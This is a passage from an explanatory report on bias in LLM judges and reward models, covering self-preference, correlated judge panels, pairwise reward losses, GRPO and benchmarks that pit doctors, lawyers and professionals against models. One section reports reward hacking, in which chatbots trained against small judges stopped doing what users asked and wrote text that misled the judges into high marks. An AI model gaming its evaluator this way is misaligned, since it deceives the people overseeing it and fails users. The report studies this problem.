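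To find out what those traces were, Li, Sun and colleagues had another model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite the answers. Removing distinctive style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing layout cut it to 9.8%. Changing the wording cut it to 11.2% but had almost no effect on the score for Llama and Gemini. The rewriter may have added its own style, so each drop may not be due only to the feature that was changed.

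Benchmark builders can't always avoid preference leakage, because developers rarely disclose all their training data. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests keeping one model family for judging and never testing it, but warns that overlapping training data may leave some of the bias in place.

### What a panel of judges can remove

A panel of judges from different developers reduces the influence of any one judge's preference for its own text or text from related models, but it can't remove a preference that all the judges share.

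Suppose a professional and a model write equally good answers, and five judges compare them. All five have a source bias of b = 1, and the judge from the model's own family has an additional bias of 0.5.

| Who judges | Average lean toward the model | Model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 50% |
| The related judge alone | 1.5 | 82% |
| All five judges, averaging their leans | 1.1 | 75% |
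| The four unrelated judges | 1.0 | 73% |

Adding unrelated judges to the panel brings the win rate closer to 73%, but never below it. Majority voting can make the result worse. If five unrelated judges each choose the model's answer 73% of the time, and their choices are independent, the majority chooses it 88% of the time. The vote removes many of the individual judges' random mistakes in the professional's favor, but it doesn't remove their shared preference for the model's answers.

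In practice, the choices aren't independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide less information than five independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons, ignoring the correlation made one system look significantly better when a proper analysis did not.

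*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine judges gave about as much information as two independent ones, and that the best single judge was more accurate than the panel. Using judges from different model families may not help, because *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing families under one shared prompt didn't make their errors independent.

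Agreement among judges can also hide a shared bias. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of a response's wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Changing the order of the responses or adding another judge with the same tendency would not have exposed the difference.

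Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to pull each judge's scores toward the panel's consensus, which raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. Much of the disagreement among their judges was evidently error. But they warn that the method can reinforce a bias that most of the judges share.

A benchmark builder who suspects self-preference or family preference can leave out judges related to the model being scored, where those relationships are known. If every judge marks down professionals' writing because it finds that writing less predictable, choosing different LLM judges won't fix the scale, and the builder needs human ratings of the same pairs.

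## Training reward models on human and model answers

When a reward model favours either human or model answers, this bias can affect the chatbot that developers train on its scores. The harm depends on how the human answers entered the training data, who labelled them, and whether the favoured feature varies among the chatbot's own answers.

### How human answers enter preference data

Early projects had people compare human answers with model answers, and people could prefer either one. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI collected people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and some comparisons included a summary by the post's author. In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT project had people compare a model's answers to questions with those of human demonstrators.

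Other methods assume that the human answer is better instead of comparing the two. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), from 2024, treats the answer in an existing training set as the winner and the model's own answer to the same prompt as the loser. This turns every demonstration into a preference pair without preference labelling.

Cost has also changed who does the labelling. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links the growth of research on LLM judges to the price of human preference data. Some recent experiments use no human-written answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used pairs of model-written answers from the preference data released with Tulu 3, an open model. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained on "expert demonstrations"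 written by GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 rather than by people. These research projects don't establish what the largest developers do with the human-written answers they pay for.

### The pairwise loss

Training on pairs of chosen and rejected answers usually adjusts a reward model r to reduce

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

which amounts to fitting a Bradley–Terry model. In the ice example, the reward model gave the teacher's answer 1.3 and the chatbot's 2.1. If the label says that the chatbot's answer is better, the difference is 0.8 and the loss is 0.37. If the label says that the teacher's is better, the difference is −0.8 and the loss is 1.17, so training pushes harder to change the scores.

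With this formula, the reward model will use any feature that helps predict which answer has the "chosen" label, because doing so lowers the loss, whether or not the feature reflects quality.

### When the human answer always wins

Suppose every cross-source pair in the training data has the human answer as the chosen one. Let *a* be a bonus that the reward model gives to human-written text, and let d be the human answer's lead on everything else. The loss is then −log σ(d + a), which falls whenever *a* rises, whatever the value of d. For two answers that are otherwise equal, it falls as follows:

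| Bonus for human authorship, a | Predicted chance that the human answer wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

If human answers win every comparison with chatbot answers, the bonus that the reward model gives them has no best value, because a larger bonus always fits the data better. In practice, training ends after a fixed number of steps, or a penalty on large weights stops the growth, so the size of the bonus depends on those settings and not on how good the human answers were. Adding more pairs of chatbot answers doesn't help, since the bonus applies to neither answer. The bonus does have a best value if human answers sometimes lose. For example, if raters chose the human answer in 95 of 100 otherwise equal pairs, the best-fitting bonus would be log(95/5), or about 2.9.

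A reward model isn't given the author of an answer and has to infer it from the text. In the earlier example, markdown appears only in the model's answer in 81% of pairs and only in the professional's in 1%. If the professional always wins and markdown is the only feature available, the best-fitting penalty for it is log(81/1), or 4.4. The penalty is large but finite because in some pairs only the professional's answer has markdown. Length, punctuation and stock phrases would also help identify the author, and once the features together do so for every training pair, their combined weight can again grow without limit. A chatbot trained on the resulting scores would be rewarded for dropping its headings even where readers found them useful.

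*Inverse-RLignment* (2024) warns that when the chosen answers are demonstrations and the rejected ones come from the model in training, the reward model may learn what distinguishes the two writers instead of what makes an answer good. It proposes having a copy of the model, fine-tuned on the demonstrations, write the chosen answer and the original model write the rejected one. This should make the two sources more alike, but probably won't remove the difference, since fine-tuning on human text also teaches the copy some human habits of style.

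The clearest demonstration comes from researchers who wanted the effect. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024), in *ReMoDetect*, set out to build a detector of model-written text. They took a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project and trained it further on questions that both people and ChatGPT had answered, always marking ChatGPT's answer as chosen. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly picked model-written text gets a higher score than a randomly picked human-written one. Against text by GPT-4, averaged over three kinds of writing, it changed as follows:

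| Training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original reward model | 79.0% |
| Further training with ChatGPT's answer always chosen | 90.5% |
| The same, with a penalty for changing scores on the original training data | 95.5% |
| The same, with half-rephrased human text ranked in the middle | 97.9% |

The final version also reached 98.6% on text by Claude 3 Opus, although none of its training text came from a Claude model, so it had learned something general about model-written text. The labels here were the reverse of SPIN's. Training the reward model to prefer human text might take longer, because the original model already scored model-written text higher, but the loss works the same way in both directions.

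In the third row, the penalty kept the model's scores on the original data close to their old values, but the separation between human and model text still improved. A developer who tested such a model only on familiar preference pairs of chatbot answers might notice very little change.

Wiliński and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when both sources of answers were models. They trained a reward model to tell GPT-5.1's demonstrations from answers by a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. It used only eight features of each answer and their combinations. The features included the answer's length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another model. The reward model's AUROC on new prompts was 0.83 for answers written for adults and 0.91 for answers written for children. But when it picked the best of 16 answers by the smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged its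 choice better than a random one of the 16 only 58% of the time. One reason is that telling two models' answers apart is a different task from ranking answers by one model. Wiliński and colleagues also suggest that the 16 answers were often too similar to rank well.

The same study tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies a similar pairwise loss to the chatbot itself, without a separate reward model. The demonstration was always the chosen answer. After DPO alone, an ordinary chatbot, Qwen2.5 3B, won 46.9% of its comparisons with the original, no detectable improvement. Fine-tuning the chatbot to imitate the same demonstrations gave a win rate of 79.0%, and DPO after that fine-tuning gave 82.0%. DPO alone may not have helped because the chatbot's answers at first differed from the demonstrations in many irrelevant ways that DPO could exploit, and imitation may have removed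 most of these differences. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and DPO's settings may also have suited one starting point better.

### When a biased judge supplies the labels

If an LLM judge labels the pairs, the reward model learns the judge's bias. When two answers are equally good, a judge with a source bias of b = 1 picks the model's answer 73% of the time, because σ(1) = 0.73. The reward model then minimizes its loss by giving model-written text a bonus of 1. More labels from the same judge only make the estimate of that bonus more precise. Checking the reward model against held-out labels won't reveal the error, because the same judge produced them.

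Having people label some of the pairs reduces the bonus for model-written answers. If people label half of the equally good pairs, splitting 50–50, and the judge labels the other half, the model's answer wins 61.6% of the time overall. The best-fitting bonus then falls to log(61.6/38.4), or 0.47. It reaches zero only if the judge labels none of these pairs or someone corrects the judge's labels.

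When a judge is biased toward some feature, a reward model can learn that bias even if human-written answers are left out of its training data. Suppose the judge favors markdown more than people do. Two chatbots' answers can differ in markdown as easily as a chatbot's and a lawyer's can, so the reward model can learn the bias from pairs of chatbot answers and then apply it to the lawyer's answers.

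The choice of training data affects a reward model's preferences. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a test on 977 prompts with answers from eight models. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did. Those trained on Tulu's preference data also favoured Tulu's answers more than those trained on Skywork's did. This resembles preference leakage, and this comparison also would not reveal a preference that all the reward models share.

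### How reward models score human text

Lee and colleagues first measured how an ordinary reward model, before their extra training, scores human-written and model-written text. On short stories, it usually scored GPT-4's text higher than people's, with an AUROC of 92.8%. The average over three kinds of writing was 79.0%, so the other two, news and biomedical text, averaged about 72%. Three other reward models, built on Gemma and Llama, also scored model-written stories higher, and the larger of the two Gemma models separated the sources better than the smaller one.

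Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to how developers train chatbots. A chatbot optimised to score well on reward models gets higher scores than human writers, who never trained against one. This is plausible, and it fits the smaller gap on biomedical text written by experts, which may have had less weight in chatbot training. But the study had no human ratings of the texts. If readers also preferred GPT-4's stories, some or all of the gap would be justified.

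Prompted judges show the same preference. For *HREF*, a benchmark of instruction following, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had four judges, two from the GPT-4 series and two from Llama 3.1, compare model answers directly with human-written ones. All four strongly preferred the models' answers. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the judges favored the models' style and overlooked correctness, but people didn't rate these pairs, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

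Direct measurements of this kind appear to be few, and without human ratings these two can't give a value for b.

### What cancels in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the reward model usually scores only answers that the chatbot wrote. A bonus that is the same for every model-written answer has no effect here.

This is easy to check for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that both Liu and Wiliński used. The chatbot writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer gets an advantage,

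advantage of answer i = (r_i − average of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones. Adding a constant b to every reward also raises the average by b, so each reward's difference from the average stays the same. The standard deviation doesn't change either, so neither do the advantages.

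A bonus behaves differently when it depends on how strongly an answer shows some style. In this example, answer A is the best and the plainest, and answer C is the worst and the most heavily styled. The advantages are in brackets.

| Answer | Quality | Amount of style | Reward for quality only | With 5 added to every answer | With 1 added per unit of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 (+1.22) | 8 (+1.22) | 3 (−0.71) |
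| B | 2 | 1 | 2 (0) | 7 (0) | 3 (−0.71) |
| C | 1 | 3 | 1 (−1.22) | 6 (−1.22) | 4 (+1.41) |

The bonus of 5 changes nothing. The bonus for style reverses the ranking, so training now makes the worst answer more likely. The next group of answers will contain more style, and the most heavily styled of them will again score highest.

How much style training adds depends on when extra style starts to make answers worse for readers. Suppose an amount t of style is worth t − t²/4 to people, which peaks at 1 when t = 2. If the judge adds a bonus of 0.5 per unit of style, its score peaks at t = 3, where the style is worth 0.75 to people. If the bonus is 1 per unit, the peak moves to t = 4, where the style is worth 0 to people, the same as no style. If readers didn't mind excess style at all, the reward would have no peak and training would keep adding style.

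Real source bias is probably mostly a matter of degree, because a judge reacts to traits of the text, and a chatbot's answers have those traits to different extents. In the simulated conference described earlier, human-written research papers scored higher after an LLM rephrased 40% of their text, although their authors stayed the same. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that reward models overvalued more frequent tokens when scoring every possible one-token reply to prompts about values. Token frequency also varies by degree, though one-token replies are very different from full answers.

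A fixed bonus for model-written text still matters in a few situations. If a developer scores a mixed pool of human and model answers and keeps only those above a threshold, the bonus will push human answers out of the training set. It also puts a human answer at a disadvantage when that answer is added to a group of model-written candidates. On a scale with a maximum, the bonus can raise several answers to the top score and erase the differences between them.

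### Training chatbots against LLM judges

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot is trained for a long time against an imperfect judge. They had a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, score answers from 0 to 9 and treated its scores as correct. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges, which were versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave a score immediately, while the reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first. Most of the reasoning judges were trained to imitate the large model's reasoning. The researchers then trained three small chatbots against the judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the large model score the chatbots' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

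| Judge used in training | Agreement with the large model (Krippendorff's alpha) | The large model's scores for the trained chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without the large model's reasoning to imitate | 0.86 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitating the large model | 0.86 | Kept rising |
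| 8B, reasoning, imitating the large model | 0.89 | Kept rising |

Agreement on a fixed test set did not predict these outcomes. The rubric-aided judge agreed most closely with the large model, yet the chatbots trained against it still received nearly full marks from it while the large model's scores for them dropped. Researchers call raising the score without doing the job better *reward hacking*. Larger judges without reasoning delayed it but didn't prevent it, and a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot didn't prevent it either.

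The researchers had to read the answers to see that the reasoning judges had not worked as well as they seemed to. In more than 100 examples they inspected, a Llama 3.1 8B chatbot trained against the 4B reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. Instead, it wrote text that misled both the judge and the large model into giving high marks. Rewriting the large model's instructions to target this trick didn't help.

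The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing questions of Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose this chatbot's answers over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which put the chatbot above Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's hard prompts, it scored 39%. A second chatbot, trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on hard prompts. A second judge from another developer is therefore a weak check on a chatbot trained against the first.

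Every answer in these experiments was model-written, so a constant source bias can't have contributed. The chatbots learned to produce more of something that the judges scored too highly. Training could exploit a judge that overrates chatbot style in the same way, though Liu and colleagues didn't measure style separately. Their standard of truth was also an LLM, so the best evidence that quality fell is the researchers' own reading of the answers.

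Wiliński and colleagues report a less extreme case. They started from a chatbot that had already been trained to imitate the demonstrations and won 79.0% of comparisons with the original. Training it to maximise its helpfulness and harmlessness scores lowered the win rate to 73.8%. Training it instead to resemble the demonstrations on eight features, including those two scores, raised the win rate to 85.8%. They also refitted the reward model during training, because a cue that separates the chatbot from the demonstrations at the start may stop doing so later. With human demonstrations, refitting might keep the reward model from rewarding an authorship cue long after the chatbot has matched it. The features still need to be checked, since a separate analysis in the study identified length as a shortcut. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged all these comparisons, so the gains may partly reflect its preferences.

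### Human-written answers as references

A judge can also use a human-written answer as a reference instead of scoring it. In *HREF*, the judge reads this reference while comparing two model answers. Sixteen annotators, who did not see the reference, supplied four verdicts on each of 1,752 pairs. Lyu and colleagues counted how often each judge matched the most common verdict among three of a pair's four.

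| Judge | Without a reference | With a human-written reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.8% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| The smallest Llama 3.1 model | 58.7% | 56.8% |

By the same measure, a human annotator matched the other three 67.0% of the time. The overall gains are modest, but they vary widely between tasks. With the reference, Llama 70B gained about 8 points on questions with a supplied passage and 7 on reasoning over numbers. It lost 3 points on brainstorming, where one person's list of ideas is a poor guide to whether another list is good, and 5 on fact checking. The smallest judge probably couldn't make good use of the extra text.

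Lyu and colleagues also tried references written by GPT-4 Turbo, but all four judges agreed with people more when the reference was human-written. Simple programs that pick whichever answer looks more like the reference agreed with people more when the reference was model-written, because model-written answers resemble each other in style.

Model-written references can still be useful. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), giving a small judge, Qwen3 4B, a reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 60.1% to 70.3%. Letting the judge reason before its verdict, without a reference, raised accuracy to 78.8%. For the smallest model tested, the reference added only about 1 point, to 45.8%, which is worse than guessing. These gains aren't comparable with those in *HREF* because the test questions and judges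 differ.

Developers can use human answers as references, which avoids training pairs that the human answer always wins. The judge then compares two model answers with the human one beside them, so authorship can't predict the label. The judge's preference for particular features can still affect the label, as it can in any pair from the same source.

The effect of a reference is less clear when one of the two candidates is human-written. A human-written reference might offset a judge's preference for model style, or it might lead the judge to favor whichever answer sounds more like the reference. Neither study tested this. A developer could do so by having the judge score the same pairs of human and model answers with a human-written reference, with a model-written one and with none, then comparing the win rates with those from human raters.

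## Benchmarks that score professionals and models together

A claim that a model has matched doctors or lawyers depends on how those people wrote their answers and who graded them. A doctor who types a quick reply sets a different standard from a consultant who spends a day on a report. Some benchmarks use human experts to grade both human and model answers, while others use a judge model for both. In a study of the Brazilian bar exam, examiners graded the human answers and a judge model graded the model answers.

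### GDPval

The human answers in *GDPval* come from the people who wrote the tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each professional wrote a request based on their own work, along with the report, spreadsheet or slide deck that answers it. The work averaged about seven hours per task. Each task then went through at least three reviews, and the experts revised it in response to comments.

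These conditions favour the professionals. The professional who wrote a task knows what it requires and may have improved the deliverable after review, whereas the model reads the request once and must produce a finished file. In a separate test, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the attached files, and GPT-5 did worse. A colleague from the same occupation might also have struggled with the shorter requests. *GDPval* compares models with the person who designed the task, which is probably a higher standard than comparing them with an average member of the occupation.

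For the main results, other experts from the occupation ranked the unlabeled deliverables. Each model attempted each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons.

That figure counts ties as wins for the model, so a model that matched the professionals would score above 50%. If 10% of comparisons were ties, each side would win 45% outright and the model would score 55%. Against Claude Opus 4.1, the professionals won outright 52.4% of the time. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how current models compare with professionals.

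The experts could sometimes have guessed which work came from a model, because the researchers removed model names from filenames but left the content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, which hinted at their source but were also formatting errors. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its layout eliminated the squares, and its win rate rose by 5 points. If experts also marked down work because they recognised it as a model's, the published win rates are too low. The crowd workers in the study by Zhu and colleagues preferred whichever text was labelled as human, though a professional checking a spreadsheet may care less about who made it.

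### What a five-point gap in agreement means

Patwardhan and colleagues built their automated grader on GPT-5. Each verdict is 1 if the model's deliverable is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement on a deliverable is

agreement = E[1 − |H − A|],

where H is an expert's verdict, A is the grader's and E means the average over the available verdicts. Matching verdicts count 1, opposite verdicts count 0, and a tie paired with a win or a loss counts 0.5. On this measure, the grader's agreement with experts was 65.7%, and the experts' agreement with each other was 70.8%.

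Subtracting chance agreement from both figures makes the 5-point gap proportionally larger. Two raters who pick either side with equal probability and never choose a tie agree 50% of the time. If they choose a win, a tie or a loss with equal probability, their expected agreement is 56%, because a tie paired with a win or a loss earns half credit.

| Assumption about verdicts | Chance level | Grader and expert, above chance | Two experts, above chance | Grader's share of the experts' figure |
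|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split, no ties | 50% | 15.7 points | 20.8 points | 75% |
| Win, tie and loss equally likely | 56% | 10.1 points | 15.2 points | 67% |

Beyond chance, the grader therefore agrees with experts between two-thirds and three-quarters as much as experts agree with each other. The experts' own agreement is also modest. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, about 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5's work.

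Chance agreement also depends on how good the model is. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's only 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two raters who chose GPT-4o at random at that rate would agree on 0.875² + 0.125² = 78% of pairs. A grader that always chose the professional would agree with the experts on 87.5%. For GPT-5, which won 39% of the time, the same calculations give 52% and 61%. Including weak models can therefore raise average agreement even if the grader can't tell good work from bad, and agreement will tend to fall as models approach the professionals' level. Patwardhan and colleagues found that both kinds of agreement were highest for the weakest models.

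The grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with one another when it graded models from companies other than OpenAI, and was lower for OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to self-preference, which is plausible for a grader based on GPT-5, but confirming it would require showing that the grader gives OpenAI's models a higher win rate than the experts do. They also excluded 12 tasks from the calculation because the grader, which has no internet access and can run only Python, couldn't mark them reliably. They offer the grader as a cheaper substitute for human grading, which they still prefer.

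The same formula gives a much better result when the judge has simpler decisions to make, such as whether a file contains a particular value rather than which of two reports is better. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks with drawings, scans and maps, splits each task into an average of 71 pass-or-fail criteria. Its judge, GPT-6 Luna, agreed with experts on 96.2% of verdicts, and the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. Chance agreement was 57.6%, so the judge achieved 91% of the experts' agreement beyond chance. The comparison with experts covered 50 tasks and concentrated on the more important criteria, so agreement on the rest may differ. The judge was somewhat lenient, passing 7.1% of the criteria that experts had failed and failing 2.1% of those they had passed.

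*MKA* ranks only models, not professionals, although experts wrote a reference deliverable for each task. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 73.3% of the weighted criteria. An expert would presumably score close to 100% on their own rubric, but a colleague might not.

Singh and colleagues also ran Gemini 4 Carbon on *GDPval*'s public tasks and scored its work against the published rubrics. It met 88.1% of the criteria, weighted by importance. This score doesn't measure how often Gemini beat the professionals, and it can't be compared with Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6%.

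### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scores doctors and models on one rubric-based scale. It contains 525 cases in which a clinician asks for help, and doctors developed a separate rubric for each, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent project that tests models on medical benchmarks. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's results as scores out of 100.

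| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians, running GPT-5.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The physicians had unlimited time and could use the internet, but they may not have spent long on each answer. A physician replying to a colleague usually stops once the question is answered, while a rubric awards points for every item covered. Unless the physicians know that completeness earns points, they may leave out things that any colleague would take for granted.

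The choice of cases probably worked against the models. About a third came from sessions in which doctors looked for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations 3.5 times as often as they would otherwise have appeared. If those conversations were harder for models than for doctors, GPT-5.4's lead would be larger on an ordinary sample. But OpenAI also designed the benchmark and tested its own products on it. The Decoder notes that it is unclear how much of ChatGPT for Clinicians' 11-point lead over GPT-5.4 comes from its clinical features and how much from how OpenAI built the benchmark.

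GPT-5.4 outscored the physicians by only 4.4 points. An automated judge could have produced that entire lead if it favored model-written answers by 4.4 points more than doctors would have when grading both sources. The bias would have to be much larger to produce all of ChatGPT for Clinicians' 15.3-point lead.

OpenAI had made a similar claim about an earlier benchmark, HealthBench, for which it worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, describes HealthBench's grader as a single model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI checked afterwards against agreement among physicians. Such a check can reveal source bias only if the results are reported separately for doctors' answers and models' answers.

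Newer models score higher. LLM Reference's tracking page, *HealthBench Professional*, ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first of three models, with 60.5. *InclusionMed* ran 22 models on the benchmark, eight times per case. Among the ten that did best across its five medical benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61.4 in each of five kinds of clinical work, while Qwen3.8 Max scored 34.3 on treatment planning and 47.9 on assessment and diagnosis. All 22 entries are models, so comparing them with doctors requires OpenAI's April score of 43.7 for doctors. That comparison is fair only if both runs used the same judge in the same way.

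A single average for doctors also can't show where models are ahead. All ten leading models did best on communicating with patients, with a median of 69.1. Their scores on safety and ethics ranged from 21.0 to 62.5. Doctors' scores probably vary by topic too, so showing that models match doctors in psychiatry, for example, would require the doctors' psychiatry score.

### The length adjustment and short human answers

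HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length. Long answers have an advantage under a rubric because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion, and the adjustment removes some of that advantage. The size of the deduction strongly affects the comparison when one source writes much more than the other.

In an invented example, a doctor's 80-word answer earns 45 points and a chatbot's 400-word answer earns 60. The deduction rates below are also invented.

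| Points deducted per 100 words | Doctor | Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 60.0 | Chatbot ahead by 15 |
| 2 | 43.4 | 52.0 | Chatbot ahead by 8.6 |
| 5 | 41.0 | 40.0 | Doctor ahead by 1 |

As with style control, the right rate of deduction depends on how useful the extra words are to the reader. A deduction that starts only above a certain length would treat the doctor's 80 words and a chatbot's 150 alike. Any deduction for length can only lower the chatbot's score, so it can't give the doctor points for facts that were too obvious to mention.

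The order of the steps also affects the result. According to *InclusionMed*, the adjustment applies to each answer before averaging, and only the final average has to fall within the reporting range. If two answers score −20 and 60 after the deduction, their average is 20, but it would be 30 if negative scores were first raised to zero. The full penalty for a long answer that earns few points therefore counts toward the average, which favors writers whose weak answers are short.

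Giving professionals and models the same length limit avoids having to choose a rate. *MedRealMM* (2026) uses consultations from JD Health, a Chinese online service that strictly limits the length of each doctor's reply. The benchmark adds a length limit to the rubric for each case, so models have to be brief too. The doctors' original replies provide a starting point for the rubrics, but the judge doesn't compare the models' answers with them.

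### The Brazilian bar exam

In *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025) gave four models 21 recent papers from the written stage of the Brazilian bar exam. Each paper consists of drafting one legal document and answering four questions. OpenAI's o1 marked the models' work out of 10, using the official sample answers and mark tables, and the pass mark was 6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 7.93 and passed all 21 papers. GPT-4o averaged 6.87 and passed 18.

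To check o1, the researchers found three papers that successful candidates had posted online, typed up the handwritten answers and had o1 mark them.

| Paper | Examiners' mark | o1's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | 10.00 | 9.80 |
| Civil law | 6.10 | 7.50 |
| Labour law | 8.15 | 8.15 |

Pires and colleagues describe the agreement between o1's scores and the examiners' as a strong correlation, but three papers are far too few to establish one. One paper had a perfect score, so only the other two could show whether o1 was too lenient, and it gave one of them 1.4 points more than the examiners did. The exact match in labour law came partly from errors that cancelled out. o1 gave 0.4 more than the examiners for the legal document, 0.1 more on each of two questions and 0.6 less on another.

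An error of 1.4 points would affect the two leading models very differently. Subtracting 1.4 from every mark would leave Claude with 16 passes out of 21, but GPT-4o with only 9. No examiner marked the models' answers, so the 1.4 points is not an estimate of o1's error on them. The check also included no failed papers, so it can't show whether o1 gives too high a mark to work that falls just short of 6.

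The candidates also had to keep the legal document to 150 lines and each answer to 30, while the researchers set no such limits for the models. A longer answer can cover more items in the mark table, so the models could have had an advantage even with a fair judge. Pires and colleagues acknowledge the missing limits and suggest that official examiners mark the models' answers.

### GRAND-ROUNDS and PrecepTron

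Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) combined data from seven earlier studies for GRAND-ROUNDS, which they describe in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*. The collection contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers by 160 clinicians and nine models. Senior doctors and trainees wrote consultation notes in one study, and internal medicine doctors diagnosed emergency patients in another. Two studies tested doctors with and without GPT-4, so some of the clinicians' answers may not be purely human-written.

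Buckley and colleagues had three frontier models use the published rubrics to mark the same answers the physicians marked. These are the average marks on two of the tasks, as percentages of the maximum.

| Task | Physicians | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing "landmark" cases, with a 19-point rubric | 74% | 74% | 59% | 57% |
| Diagnosing cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 88% | 77% | 80% | 71% |

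On the landmark cases, the judges' averages differed by up to 17 points. No judge was consistently strict or lenient. Claude was the harshest of the three on the journal's cases, but it averaged 82% on emergency cases, compared with the physicians' 78%.

A judge's general strictness cancels out when the judge marks both sources, but not when a researcher has a judge mark a new model and compares the result with physicians' marks for clinicians. Suppose physicians would give the new model 74% on the landmark cases, the same as a group of clinicians. If Claude's usual strictness applies, it will give the model about 57%, and the model will look 17 points worse than the clinicians. With Gemini as the judge, the two would look equal. The bar exam study has this design, since o1 marked the models and the pass mark comes from human examiners' scale.

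Buckley and colleagues trained PrecepTron, a version of the open model Qwen3 32B, on physicians' scores so that its scoring would match theirs more closely. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Training used only 2 to 46 cases per task. Most answers had high scores, so the researchers repeated the low-scoring ones to stop PrecepTron from always giving the most common score. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the physicians on cases outside the training set.

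| Task | Qwen3 32B before training | PrecepTron | Best of the three frontier judges | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases | 82% | 92% | 87% | 92% |
| Landmark cases | 46% | 61% | 68% | 67% |
| Patient management | 72% | 80% | 84% | 95% |
| Consultation notes | 76% | 81% | 82% | 77% |
| Emergency cases | 87% | 91% | 91% | 88% |

The 15-point gain on the landmark cases came from 93 marked answers to just two cases. Adding examples to the prompt was much less reliable. Five marked examples lowered the untrained model's agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%.

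Agreement is measured loosely, because a mark counts as correct if it is within 1 point on a 0-to-5 scale, or within 10% of the maximum on the other tasks. On emergency cases, training raised agreement by 4 points while weighted kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60. The figures in the last column come only from answers that at least two physicians had marked, so the comparison with PrecepTron isn't exact.

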